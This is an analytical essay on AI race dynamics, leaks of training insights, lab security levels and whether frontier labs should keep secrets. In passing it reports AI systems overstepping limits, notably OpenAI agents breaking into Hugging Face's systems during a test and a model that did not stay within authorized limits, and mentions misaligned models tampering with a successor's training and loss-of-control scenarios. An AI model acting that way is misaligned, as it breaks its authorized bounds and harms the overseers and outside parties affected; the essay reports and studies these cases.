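Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and enmity is 1. The leader has a capability of 1.0 and the follower has 0.4. The follower abandons all precautions and scores 0.4. The leader can choose a safety of 0.6 and still match that score, so the risk of disaster is 0.4. If a leak raises the follower's capability to 0.7, the lead halves to 0.3. The leader can then match the follower's score only with a safety of 0.3 or less, and the risk rises to 0.7 at a safety of 0.3.

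In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. At an enmity of 0.5, the same leader could take full precautions before the leak but would choose a safety of 0.6 after it. The follower would not lower its safety below 0.3, because winning at that level would be worth 0.3 to it, the same as letting the leader win (half of 0.6). The leak still makes the race more dangerous, but the risk rises from 0 to 0.4 instead of from 0.4 to 0.7.

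A leak can also bring another team into the race. If μ and enmity are both 1 and everyone knows everyone's capability, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

### Does it help to know where a rival stands?

A team that knows only its own capability has to guess whether it is ahead. With two teams and an enmity of 1, its best choice in this model is to set safety at half its capability, so the leader in the example would choose 0.5. The leader would then raise its safety to 0.6 if both teams learned that the follower was at 0.4, and cut it to 0.2 if they learned that the follower was at 0.8.

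The effect of a theft on safety depends partly on whether the victim notices, and often it doesn't. If the follower secretly goes from 0.4 to 0.7 and nobody had expected a theft, the leader keeps its safety at 0.5. If both teams learn how close they now are, the leader lowers its safety to 0.3. Discovering a theft can make a lab less careful, although a lab that constantly suspects theft might cut corners without any evidence.

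The table shows the average risk of disaster in a race between two teams, calculated with the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues. When μ is large, capability matters more to the outcome and cutting corners matters less.

| μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
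| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. More information generally means more danger, but in the last row, where enmity and μ are both low, teams that know each other's capabilities run less risk than teams that know only their own. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Today's labs know much more about their own position.

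The model also exaggerates the value of a small lead, because the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. It uses "decisiveness" to mean how strongly a lead affects the chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 1, a team with a lead of 0.1 after subtracting safety wins about 52% of the time. At 6 it wins 65% of the time, and at 50 it almost always wins.

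In the model's main example, where enmity is 0.9, sharing information about capabilities makes the race safer if decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous if it is above 6. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less, while teams that learn they are close have a reason to cut corners. That reason is weak when decisiveness is low, because luck will probably decide the winner anyway.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because Soviet leaders boasted about their production. The United States quickly built up its own force, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Accurate intelligence might have prevented some of that buildup. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, by contrast, intensified competition by revealing that the two countries were close. The United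 States sped up a delayed program and launched its own satellite four months later.

These examples make the mechanism more plausible but don't test it, because the researchers chose one case to fit each combination of large or small gap and public or private information. The researchers mention espionage as a way capabilities can become public, but leave the decision to spy and the theft of know-how to later work.

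### When helping the follower reduces the risk

A leak of know-how can make a race safer if a follower is taking dangerous risks because it is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race in which each country chooses whether to deploy a risky technology now or wait until it understands it better. A follower that is far behind has little to gain from hurrying, but one that is fairly close and badly wants to stop the leader from winning may deploy something dangerous because it expects to lose otherwise. If that follower catches up, it has a reasonable chance of winning without taking such a risk, and the shared risk falls.

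This result differs from the example in which a leak raised the risk from 0.4 to 0.7 because Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions, and in their model the follower never wins by taking risks. Which model fits better depends on whether the leader or the follower is more likely to cause the disaster.

A leader could also share know-how deliberately. *The IAEA Solution* describes a deal in which a follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader gives it other discoveries in return. A follower that steals those discoveries gets them without having to agree to any limits.

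If the follower also deploys its technology, its precautions matter too. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each team takes fewer precautions when both teams' choices affect the outcome, because some of the benefit of its precautions goes to its rival. With an enmity of 1, teams that know nothing about either team's capability put half as much into safety when both projects matter equally as when only the winner's matters.

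### Do leaks make labs spend more on research?

Economists have long argued that leaks discourage research. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a company rarely keeps the full benefit of what it discovers, so it invests less than would be best for society. Michael Spence showed in 1984 that although such spillovers weaken each company's incentive to do research, they also save its rivals from repeating the same work, so an industry can get more from each dollar it spends.

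In a 2005 study of British companies, Philippe Aghion and four co-authors found a reason leaks might have the opposite effect. Companies with equally good technology have a strong incentive to innovate, because even a small lead lets them escape fierce competition. Competition can discourage a company that is far behind, because it would have to catch up before it earned much.

Suppose two labs with equally good models each earn $20 million a year. A lab one step ahead earns $150 million, and a lab two steps ahead earns $170 million. Each step costs $100 million in research, and a lead normally lasts a year. A lab one step ahead would gain only $20 million from another step, so it doesn't invest. If a leak wipes out its lead, a new step is worth $130 million and the lab invests. But if it expects the next insight to leak within six months, the step brings in at most $65 million, which is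 less than it costs.

A past leak can speed up a race, while the expectation of more leaks slows it down by discouraging investment. The first effect currently looks stronger at the frontier. The leading labs' models are very close in capability, and spending on training has risen steeply, so the prospect of leaks has evidently not deterred investors. More research may be dangerous if labs shorten safety tests to make room for it, but it isn't dangerous in itself.

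### How closely do frontier labs resemble the models?

The race between frontier labs most resembles the race models in the number of competitors and how close together they are. Several labs deploy powerful systems, so a careless lab could cause harm even if it never took the lead.

Decisiveness is probably low for now, because a lab that releases a model two months late can still find customers and compete again with the next one. It would rise if automated research let a lead of a few months grow into a commanding one, as in the earlier model of leaks. News of a rival's progress may therefore be fairly harmless or even calming today, but become more dangerous as labs approach a takeoff.

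Enmity varies widely between rivals. OpenAI and xAI have fought in court, but neither is likely to consider the other's success as bad as a catastrophe. The American and Chinese governments might come closer to that view if they thought the winner could dominate the loser. If so, a leak between two American labs should be less dangerous than the same leak from an American lab to a Chinese one.

The race models are least realistic in assuming that more safety always means less speed. RLHF made AI models both better behaved and more useful, so labs had commercial reasons to adopt it. Abiri makes a similar point about regulation, citing companies that say well-designed rules have streamlined their development. But some safety testing does delay releases, for example by a month, and a lab in a close race may cut that testing short or skip it.

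### Theft in simulated races

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which four teams, usually the American and Chinese governments and a technology company from each country, compete to develop advanced AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. Players often learned only near the end of a game that a rival had taken their work.

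Late thefts were especially destabilizing. One side often led in AI research while the other was better at hacking, so a single successful theft could reverse their positions on the final turn. In quite a few games, the side that was about to lose attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI, but fighting never improved the result.

Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. Each team rolled separately to determine whether its system was safe, and one failure was enough to cause a bad ending. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, for example, the chance that all were safe would be 64% with two systems and 51% with three. A theft that adds a developer could therefore raise the risk even if nobody became less careful.

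Facilitators explicitly gave teams the option to delay deployment in almost every game. No team delayed over an imminent safety concern, even though many players already worried about AI risk.

These results can't show how likely theft or recklessness is in reality. The rules gave teams hacking powers and let them act in secret, and a game with a final turn encourages gambling. The three facilitators had helped design the game and decided the outcome of many moves. They then analyzed their own experience, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players, including those who played Chinese officials, came from Europe or North America.

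Role-play is better at revealing sequences of events that a formal model leaves out. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can cut corners but can't attack each other. The games suggest that a leader who discovers a theft late in the race may have no time to negotiate, and that fear of domination can be as dangerous as carelessness.

### Could a narrower lead prevent domination?

Some people would accept a closer race because they fear a single winner more, since nobody could stop it if its plans were bad.

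Suppose, using invented numbers, that a large lead brings a 20% chance of an AI disaster and a 30% chance that the leader dominates everyone else. If leaks cut the chance of domination to 5% but raised the chance of disaster to 35%, the total chance of a bad outcome would fall from 50% to 40%. If they instead raised the chance of disaster to 50%, the total would rise to 55%. Someone who considers extinction much worse than dictatorship might oppose the leaks even in the first case.

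Leaks also wouldn't spread power very widely. Most frontier training methods are useful only to rivals with enough chips and engineers, so leaks would be more likely to produce three or four dominant labs than to give the public any control.

Abiri argues that giving up safety for speed is pointless because leads vanish quickly. He cites a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is a good argument against a government deregulating in the hope of a lasting advantage. It is less convincing for a lab that needs only a few months' lead to win customers or start automating its research. Such a lab might hurry even more if it expected its lead to disappear.

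### Deterrence through spying

Spying might also prevent a race, because no country could dash for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without its rivals noticing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one country tries to build a system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals can threaten to sabotage the project, for instance with cyberattacks. Each country expects this, so none tries. The paper compares this with nuclear deterrence and presents it as a situation that may soon exist, not as a call to attack AI facilities.

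A country can't threaten a project it doesn't know about, and without inspections or some other agreed way of checking, it would need spies to find out. News of progress is therefore stabilizing here, the opposite of its effect in a highly decisive race.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that this kind of deterrence would require AI projects to have security strong enough to keep their technology from terrorists and other groups, but weak enough for rival governments to observe and sabotage them. Training insights make that balance even harder to achieve. A valuable insight may fit in a kilobyte, so a spy who can report how far a project has got can probably also report how it got there. Spying that deters a country from racing could therefore also help its rival catch up.

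Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rate the stability of such a system as ambiguous, its risk of war as high, and its risk of losing control of AI as medium. They rate the risk of losing control as high for an American government project that races for dominance. These ratings are their own judgments, and they favor an international halt to dangerous AI development. But their concern about visibility seems well founded, because rival governments can spot a huge new data center more easily than a software breakthrough that makes an existing one ten times as effective.

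Better security could also make deterrence more violent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the remaining threat would be a missile strike. A government might doubt that its rival would launch one, and could be wrong. On this view, some vulnerability to spies and hackers is useful because it gives governments a response short of war. But that is a poor reason for a lab to neglect security, since the lab can't choose who exploits the weakness.

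### Have labs used their leads for safety?

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety. OpenAI had a large lead when it finished GPT-4 in 2022, and said it spent six months making the model safer before releasing it. In April 2025, when at least four competitors had matched its reasoning models, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to check new models. This is what the race models predict, though OpenAI was also releasing models more often and had automated more of its testing.

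Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since made some of their safety commitments depend on their competitors. OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework, also from April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A leak that erased Anthropic's lead could therefore remove its commitment to pause.

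OpenAI's behavior later in 2026 fits the models less well. In July, its AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI had no comfortable lead at the time, since Artificial Analysis scored OpenAI's best model level with Anthropic's in early September.

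A visible accident can evidently make a lab more careful even in a close race, but two weeks is a short pause. A rival whose methods improved 3x to 10x a year would gain only 4% to 9% in efficiency in that time. In six months, its methods would improve by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2. No frontier lab is known to have accepted a delay that long since the race became close.

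## What would it take to keep an insight secret?

A lab can make leaks rarer, but this is harder for training insights than for model weights, because a lab can't confine its insights to a few servers. It has to protect every place that holds them and try to reduce the number of those places.

### Five levels of security

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five insight security levels (ISLs), one for each class of attacker that their experts considered. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. A lab also has to protect its weights because they can reveal some of its methods.

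| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures it adds | Burden on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur, or a hacker attacking at random | Intrusion detection, private copies of AI models for internal tests | Very small |
| 2 | A capable professional making a moderate effort | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, encrypted devices and messages, exit procedures for departing staff | Small |
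| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Formal compartments with their own access lists, monitoring of staff behavior, no personal devices or removable drives | Noticeable |
| 4 | A standard operation by a leading intelligence service | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, offline networks, soundproof and shielded rooms, travel rules, reporting of relationships | Heavy, and it extends into private life |
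| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | One compartment per person, physically separate offices, government clearance or similar vetting, no remote work, possibly living on site | Severe: the rules apply even when they stop work |

The RAND team describes a lab at level 4 as likely to stop most of the attacks in its class, but says only that level 5, the highest, "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

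Companies can probably reach the first three levels by themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many AI developers already have the measures in levels 1 and 2, and compare level 3 to what security-conscious defense contractors maintain. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a lab operates, and some of their measures might be impossible without government help. Both levels also take a long time to set up, so a lab that might need level 5 in 2029 would have to start planning its buildings and staff vetting well before then.

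The experts whom RAND consulted generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive. They disagreed about whether the insights were valuable enough to justify the disruption that the higher security levels would cause.

Some government help would take very little of researchers' time. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article about stolen models, proposes that intelligence agencies warn AI companies when a foreign state targets them. Such warnings would be just as useful for protecting insights, and they wouldn't require anyone to work in a secure facility.

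### Fewer people and fewer copies

Compartmentalization means dividing information so that each person or system has only the part it needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it the central principle of insight security and illustrate it with an invented lab. The lab's training team has found a recipe that saves a great deal of compute. Dr. Chen, who works on data, needs to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of data.

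If a lab doesn't compartmentalize its training recipes, a researcher with a question about one asks on Slack. A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. An attacker who breaks into any one of those people's accounts can get the whole recipe.

At level 2, her manager asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how the results vary with the data and leaves out the recipe. At level 3, each compartment has a codeword, and monitoring software raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material. At level 4, two people must approve her request, and her copy of the summary carries a hidden mark that would identify her if the copy leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on training. Administrators who can't read technical material pass on her request, and the answer comes back on a removable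 drive, with two people required to be present.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60 people can read the Slack channel, each on a laptop and a phone, and that an attacker has a 1% chance a year of breaking into any one device. The recipe then has a 70% chance a year of leaking this way. If only 12 people can read it, each on a single laptop, the chance falls to 11%, even if the laptops are no harder to break into.

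The lab can also split the recipe between two groups, so that a spy in either group gets only half. This works for a long training pipeline, but an insight that fits in a sentence, such as the fact that reasoning training works at scale, can't be usefully split.

Compartments delay researchers while requests are approved, and they can also make researchers miss useful information. The person who writes Chen's summary doesn't know her work and may leave out the detail that would have changed her mind. She also can't notice a connection between two projects if she sees only one of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine insights from several areas, which makes the level 5 rule of one compartment per person particularly hard to follow.

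### How many spies would be left?

In the security forecast for *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Dean adapted an earlier RAND scale for weights to cover secrets. A lab reaches a given level if it has a 95% chance of stopping the corresponding attacker from stealing one kilobyte, the amount he counts as a successful theft.

The forecast also estimates how many people an attacker could recruit. Dean counted employees as having privileged access if they could see more than a tenth of the most important 20 KB from the past 30 days. He expected their number at the leading American lab to grow from about 1,000 to about 2,000 through 2026. In 2027, automated research and government involvement would let the lab cut the number to 200, and then to about 100. He expected the share of these employees passing secrets to China to rise from 0.5% to a peak of 1% in 2026.

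The table applies both rates to each group. It assumes that each person is equally likely to be a spy and that spies are recruited independently.

| People with access | Expected spies at 0.5% | Chance of at least one | Expected spies at 1% | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 20 | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99% | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 200 | 1 | 63% | 2 | 87% |
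| 100 | 0.5 | 39% | 1 | 63% |

Cutting the number of people with access isn't enough by itself. For a 95% chance of having no spy, a lab could give access to only ten people at the 0.5% rate, or five at the 1% rate. A lab that needed 100 people would have to reduce the share of spies to about one in 2,000, a tenth of Dean's lower rate, and would have to rely on vetting and monitoring to do it. Dean thought a spy among 200 people was likely and would make the top level almost impossible to reach. He didn't expect an American lab to reach it until 2028.

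Compartments would limit the damage even if the spies stayed. If a lab divided 1,000 people evenly among ten compartments, at the 0.5% rate each compartment would have a 39% chance of containing a spy, so about four of the ten would leak. Without compartments, any one of the five expected spies could take material from all ten.

Dean predicted that in 2026 American labs would make no major changes to office and employee security, and that attackers with $1 million would still be able to steal small amounts of valuable information. The labs have done more than he expected, but small teams can still get in. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters report from November 2026, describes how in July three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. They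 reached some internal systems, including OpenAI's main code repository, and told the company what they had found.

In late October, another security company, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of its models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic account records. Days later, OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help test its own defenses.

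Dean's figures for spies are much harder to check. On October 13, the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted that prosecutors had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. Alfozan is Saudi, while Dean's estimate covers only people who leak to China, and one arrest would be weak evidence of the overall rate anyway.

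### What labs do now

OpenAI had started limiting which employees had access to its secrets before the incidents of 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* summarizes a Financial Times report on what the company called "information tenting". Employees could work only on projects they were cleared for, and people developing o1, then codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who had access. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) mentions stricter staff vetting and notes that the Financial Times relied on several unnamed people close to OpenAI. Both articles draw on the same report, so they don't confirm each other.

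Much of OpenAI's work was apparently outside the tents. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that it kept most of its code in one repository, so anyone with access could see the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. It had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. OpenAI replied that the repository doesn't contain all its code or critical details of its models, and that it holds much of its most sensitive work separately under strict controls. If both accounts are accurate, OpenAI has some of the compartments that RAND describes at level 3, but has not applied them to all of its research.

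OpenAI tightened security further after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In August, according to one of Reuters's sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays another Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

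Anthropic has recruited people from American intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its staff. In its filing for a stock market listing, it says that people have applied for jobs under false identities and that it expects more to do so. It also warns that states and competitors could pressure employees after they join, which hiring checks can't prevent.

The labs also train employees to notice elicitation. In one scenario OpenAI has used, a stranger with a child befriends an employee who is at a playground with their own child, and gradually starts asking about work.

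Enforcing the rules can be intrusive. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones because it suspected them of revealing the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI later fired them for what it called violations of "clear policies for handling sensitive information". The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Anthropic has agreed to give staff from METR, the testing organization, much the same access as its employees, but no access to its model architectures.

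Labs' published safety documents often address dangers other than the loss of training insights. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes keeping models in isolated environments during research. That may stop an AI agent from carrying secrets out, but not an engineer who remembers them. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner discussed the security levels in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as a way to protect weights. He reported that DeepMind placed itself at level 0, the lowest. A lab could improve its score on such a scale while its training methods remained on Slack. It might even choose to do so, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a lab could reasonably aim for level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

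### The case for a lockdown

Aschenbrenner wanted American labs to go much further. He argued that they needed to secure their insights years before their weights, because the methods they were developing in 2024 would go into later, much more powerful models. He predicted that within 12 to 24 months the labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese government. No public case shows that this happened, though a successful spy would have left little evidence.

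He thought the secrets could be protected because only dozens of people need to know exactly how a given breakthrough works, even if many more know the basic idea. At Dean's rate of 0.5% per person, a group of 40 would have an 18% chance of including a spy, compared with 99% for a group of 1,000.

Aschenbrenner's best example is quantitative trading firms, which make money from secret mathematical strategies. Several people told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, yet these firms keep it. This shows that a company can protect compact ideas without the security of a military base. But outside California, a trading firm can often stop departing employees from joining a competitor right away, which a Californian lab can't do.

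Aschenbrenner also drew on the early history of the atomic bomb. In 1940, the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it could work in a reactor. Leo Szilard, another physicist, persuaded him not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe made a similar measurement, got it wrong and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The Germans had no published result to check his against, so they pursued heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner says this doomed the German bomb. That seems too strong, since a bomb project can fail for many reasons, but the story shows how withholding one measurement can leave a rival's mistake uncorrected.

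To the worry that security slows research, he replies that slower progress with some lead is better than no lead. In his example, security measures slow every American lab by 10%. The country would still keep 90% of its progress as an advantage over China, whereas it would have no advantage if everything leaked.

A single lab has less reason to accept the delay. If two labs' methods both improve 3x a year and one slows down by 10%, its competitor is 1.12 times as efficient after a year. At 10x a year, the competitor is 1.26 times as efficient. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which each lab gains by skipping precautions that would benefit them all. He also thinks labs would suffer less if they tightened security gradually than if the government imposed every measure at once in a crisis.

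The simple model of leaks from earlier gives a rough idea of when a lockdown is worth the slowdown it causes. In the starting case, the follower would improve half as fast as the leader if there were no leaks. If security slows the leader by 10%, leaks have to fall by at least 20% for the leader to keep its advantage. If it slows the leader by 30%, they have to fall by at least 60%. If it slows the leader by 50%, the two labs would improve at the same rate even without leaks, so no amount of secrecy would preserve a permanent lead.

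It is unknown whether level 4 would slow a lab by 10% or 30%, and the difference matters. The 10% figure is Aschenbrenner's illustration, not a measurement.

A lockdown also can't stop other labs from discovering an insight independently. If that typically takes six months, as Rethink Priorities estimated for GPT-3, even perfect secrecy would preserve the advantage from any one insight for only about that long. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and a lab could still extend its lead beyond six months by making new discoveries faster than others.

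### Who would pay for it?

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep their research cultures fairly open, partly to attract staff and partly because researchers get ideas from one another. If a lab stopped researchers from discussing their work, some might leave for a less restrictive competitor and take what they remembered with them, so the restriction could cause some of the leaks it was meant to prevent.

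The cost of repeated work is easier to estimate than the cost of lost ideas. Suppose a lab runs 200 large experiments a year at $5 million each. If compartments keep teams from learning about one another's failures, and one experiment in ten is an unnecessary repeat, the lab wastes $100 million a year. Protecting several valuable insights might still be worth that much.

Commercial pressure pushes labs to move quickly. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that for AI leaders "it is more important to them to move fast than to be secure", according to NDTV. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security program is working.

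The strictest rules would most affect researchers who are not American citizens. At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit the most sensitive insights to people cleared by a single country, such as the United States, and rule out routine sharing with foreign nationals. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals, and Mint notes that China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. Some officials in the Trump administration consider employing Chinese nationals a security risk.

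A ban based on nationality would exclude a lot of honest people. Suppose 400 of a lab's 1,000 researchers are foreign nationals and five of the 1,000 are spies. Even if all five were among the 400, which is the best case for the ban, the lab would exclude 79 honest researchers for every spy. A foreign intelligence service can also bribe or blackmail citizens, whom the ban wouldn't exclude. Some of the excluded researchers might then join a lab abroad, where their knowledge would be more useful to a foreign rival.

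Nobody seems to have measured how many researchers would leave under rules like these, so any estimate is a guess. Even so, level 3 looks worthwhile for any frontier lab, because it targets the copied files and careless sharing behind many known leaks without excluding people by nationality. The case for levels 4 and 5 is much weaker while secrets last only a few months, but it would improve if automated research made a few months' lead far more valuable.

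### Would automated research make secrets safer?

If AI systems do most of the research, fewer people need to know the results. This is the main reason Dean expected that labs could cut access from 2,000 people to about 100. AI agents also don't change employers or discuss their work at parties. A lab can give an agent only the files it needs for one task and erase its working memory afterward, which it can't do with a researcher.

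But automation also turns knowledge that used to be in people's heads into text on a server. A researcher may never write down why she gave up on an idea, but an agent usually leaves a record of what it tried and what happened. An intruder who reaches those logs could learn more than any one employee knew.

Suppose 10,000 agents each write a megabyte of notes a day. In a month, they produce 300 gigabytes, about 15% of the size of the weights in Dean's example. A lab could notice someone trying to remove all of it. But a thief would want only the best 10 kilobytes, one part in 30 million, and could use an AI system to find them before taking anything out.

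AI has already made large collections of documents easier to search, for spies as well as employees. The size and complexity of OpenAI's main repository may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now sift through it. According to a court filing, Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include several measures for this problem. At level 2, a lab controls which insights it uses as training data, since a model trained on secret notes might repeat them. At level 4, it forbids coding assistants that run on outside computers. These measures would help most if the lab also divided access among its agents as it does among its employees, so that no single agent could read everything.

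On balance, automation probably makes human spies less useful and break-ins more rewarding. A lab could delete its agents' logs quickly so that an intruder would find less. But it needs those logs to work out what its agents did, especially when they did something it hadn't authorized, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

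## What does secrecy cost outsiders, and when is sharing better?

A lab that hides its training methods from rivals often also withholds other information from regulators, outside researchers and the public. They may not learn what its newest models can do, whether its safety methods work, or who is using its strongest systems. Much of this information would do little to help a rival train a better model, so a lab could share it and still protect its most valuable insights. Some safety methods are harder to share because they are also training insights.

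### Models that outsiders don't know about

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it didn't plan to release for months. Delaney and Acharya use this example in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) to argue that policymakers can't track what AI can do inside companies. They expect the gap between internal and public models to grow as AI gets better at research, because a company has little reason to sell competitors a tool that speeds up its own work. Google already had a coding assistant, trained on its proprietary data, that only its own engineers could use.

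Early warning gives other people time to prepare. Suppose a lab's new internal model can find serious flaws in widely used software, and attackers will have an equally good model in nine months. Software companies would have eight months to find and fix the flaws if the lab let them use the model after one month, but only two months if they first heard of it when the lab released it after seven.

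Secrecy also limits what outside testers can catch. Until recently, they often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could do harm long before then, for example by tampering with its successor's training. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about the company, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model that employees use.

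### What do insiders know?

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris of the safety organization Redwood Research guessed that he would learn as much that is useful for AI safety from working at a frontier lab as from staying outside and seeing 2.5 months into the future. The lab employees he had asked gave similar answers.

He thinks the most important thing insiders know is how their lab does safety training. They know which problems come up, how the lab fixes them, how it shapes a model's character, and how it combines all this with reinforcement learning for skills. It would also help him to know how insiders react to evidence that a model is misaligned.

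He thinks early knowledge of what new models can do matters somewhat less, partly because competition now pushes labs to release them sooner. OpenAI kept o1 secret for about ten months, whereas Anthropic published test results for Mythos a month after starting to use it internally, even though it had no plans to release the model.

Shlegeris considers secret algorithms the least important of the three for safety. There have been exceptions, such as the Chinchilla result, which researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic knew before DeepMind published it. Knowing it earlier would have helped outsiders predict AI progress. But most of what he knows about the risk of misalignment doesn't depend on the details of a model's architecture.

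A competitor would probably rank algorithms much higher. If so, safety researchers and rivals mostly want different information, which makes partial disclosure more practical. The main overlap is safety training, because how a lab combines it with reinforcement learning is part of its training recipe.

Shlegeris hears rumors and talks to lab researchers all the time, so a legislator or a scientist in another field is presumably further behind than his 2.5 months. If AI sped up research, the same delay would matter much more, both for outsiders and for labs trailing the leader. Shlegeris expects the leading lab to become more secretive at that stage, because a lab with a solid lead has less need to release its best models.

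### Should a lab build AGI in secret?

Secrecy might do more good than harm if it gave the leading lab time to be careful, as Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* in 2017. Suppose a lab can finish the controls for a very powerful AI only after building the rest of it, and needs six more months to do so. A leader with no close rivals can wait. If everyone has the same algorithms, many developers will be close behind, and at least one may be willing to go ahead without the controls. The leader would have the same problem if a safe version of its AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

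Bostrom also gave a reason to let outsiders examine a team's work. A team can fool itself about safety more easily than about capability, because a weak model soon fails at its tasks while an unsafe one may seem fine. If insiders tend to be too optimistic, outside scrutiny should improve safety work more than it improves capabilities.

Kokotajlo used to favor secrecy because he thought openness would intensify the race. He explained why he had changed his mind in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025). He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He guessed that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it, and he expected companies to try to hide AGI for longer.

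In his account, only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the AI was trustworthy. An equally small group of executives and government officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. The White House would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them could leak. This group might well fail to notice if the AI was misaligned. Even if the AI was safe, the same people would control a system that could help them take over the government.

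Kokotajlo no longer thinks secrecy would slow the race much, because he expects rivals to go as fast as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to learn of any AGI project through spying, and notes that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

This is persuasive about China but less so about competing companies. A smaller American lab has no intelligence service, so an announcement might tell it something new and lead it to hurry. In race models, such news is most dangerous when a small lead could decide the outcome, which is the situation Kokotajlo has in mind. He says he isn't confident in the argument.

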